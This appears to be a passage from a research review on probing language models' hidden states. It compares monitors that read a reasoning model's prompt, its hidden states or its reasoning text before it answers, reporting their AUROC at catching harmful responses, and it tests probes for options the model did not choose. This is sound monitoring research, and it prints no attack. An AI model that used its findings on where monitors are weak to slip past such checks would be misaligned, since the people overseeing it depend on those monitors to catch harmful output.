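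Long reasoning seems to make early prediction harder. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) predicts whether the majority of five answers will be correct. A linear probe had an AUROC of 0.64 and a small neural network had 0.76 for GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, at its highest reasoning setting. This suggests that some of the information was encoded non-linearly. But the neural networks lost more accuracy than the linear probes as reasoning increased when the task was to predict the share of correct answers.

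### Reading the reasoning first

A monitor can also be applied after a model has finished reasoning but before it responds. Guan and colleagues tested this on 1,250 attempts by a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 reasoning model. For 82 prompts, some attempts produced harmful responses and others safe ones. The within-prompt score compares only attempts at the same prompt, so a monitor can't score well just by detecting dangerous requests.

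| What the monitor reads | Monitor | AUROC | Within-prompt AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt text | Fine-tuned monitor | 0.495 | 0.500 |
| Prompt text | Qwen3Guard | 0.513 | 0.500 |
| Hidden states for the reasoning | Mean probe | 0.640 | 0.611 |
| Hidden states for the reasoning | Rolling probe | 0.696 | 0.597 |
| Prompt and reasoning text | Fine-tuned monitor | 0.672 | 0.708 |
| Prompt and reasoning text | Qwen3Guard | 0.649 | 0.798 |

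The rolling probe had the highest overall AUROC, but both text monitors did considerably better within prompts once they could read the reasoning. Hidden states were useful only compared with monitors that saw just the prompt. The hidden states came from the 32-billion-parameter model as it read the reasoning, so the experiment doesn't test what the smaller model's own hidden states contained. It also doesn't use the smaller model's logits, which could have been recorded at the end of the reasoning.

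### Options the model doesn't choose

In Sion's symbolic environments, Gemma-4-31B chose between two actions, and a probe on its hidden state just before the answer had to identify a later state on the path it didn't choose. One probe did worse than a baseline that used the text and the model's choice, but it also couldn't identify states named explicitly in the prompt, so its failure is weak evidence about the model.

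A better probe had a different problem, because only two states were possible at the relevant depth, one on each path, so identifying the chosen state also revealed the unchosen one. The probe predicted the unchosen state directly and got 68.8% of pairs right, while a control that inferred it by elimination got 81.8%.

Sion then built pairs of environments in which two states on the unchosen path swapped roles. One led to a reward and the other to a dead end, while the chosen path stayed the same. The new probe identified how the chosen path continued with 75.6% accuracy. On the unchosen path, it scored 52.1%, not significantly better than the 50% expected from guessing. When the rules that differed came earlier in the prompt, accuracy on the unchosen path rose to 70.3%. The probe compares the final hidden state with the hidden states of the candidate names. In this version, those names came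 after the changed rules, so their hidden states could reflect the change.

These experiments had unusually thorough controls for information in the text, but they did not test logits as a predictor. Sion used the logits for A and B only to determine which action the model chose. The size of the gap between them might also contain information about the alternative. Linear probes predicted the difference in reward between the two paths with a score of about 0.93. A model might favour A more strongly when A's reward is much larger, and the logit gap would then track the same difference without access to hidden states.
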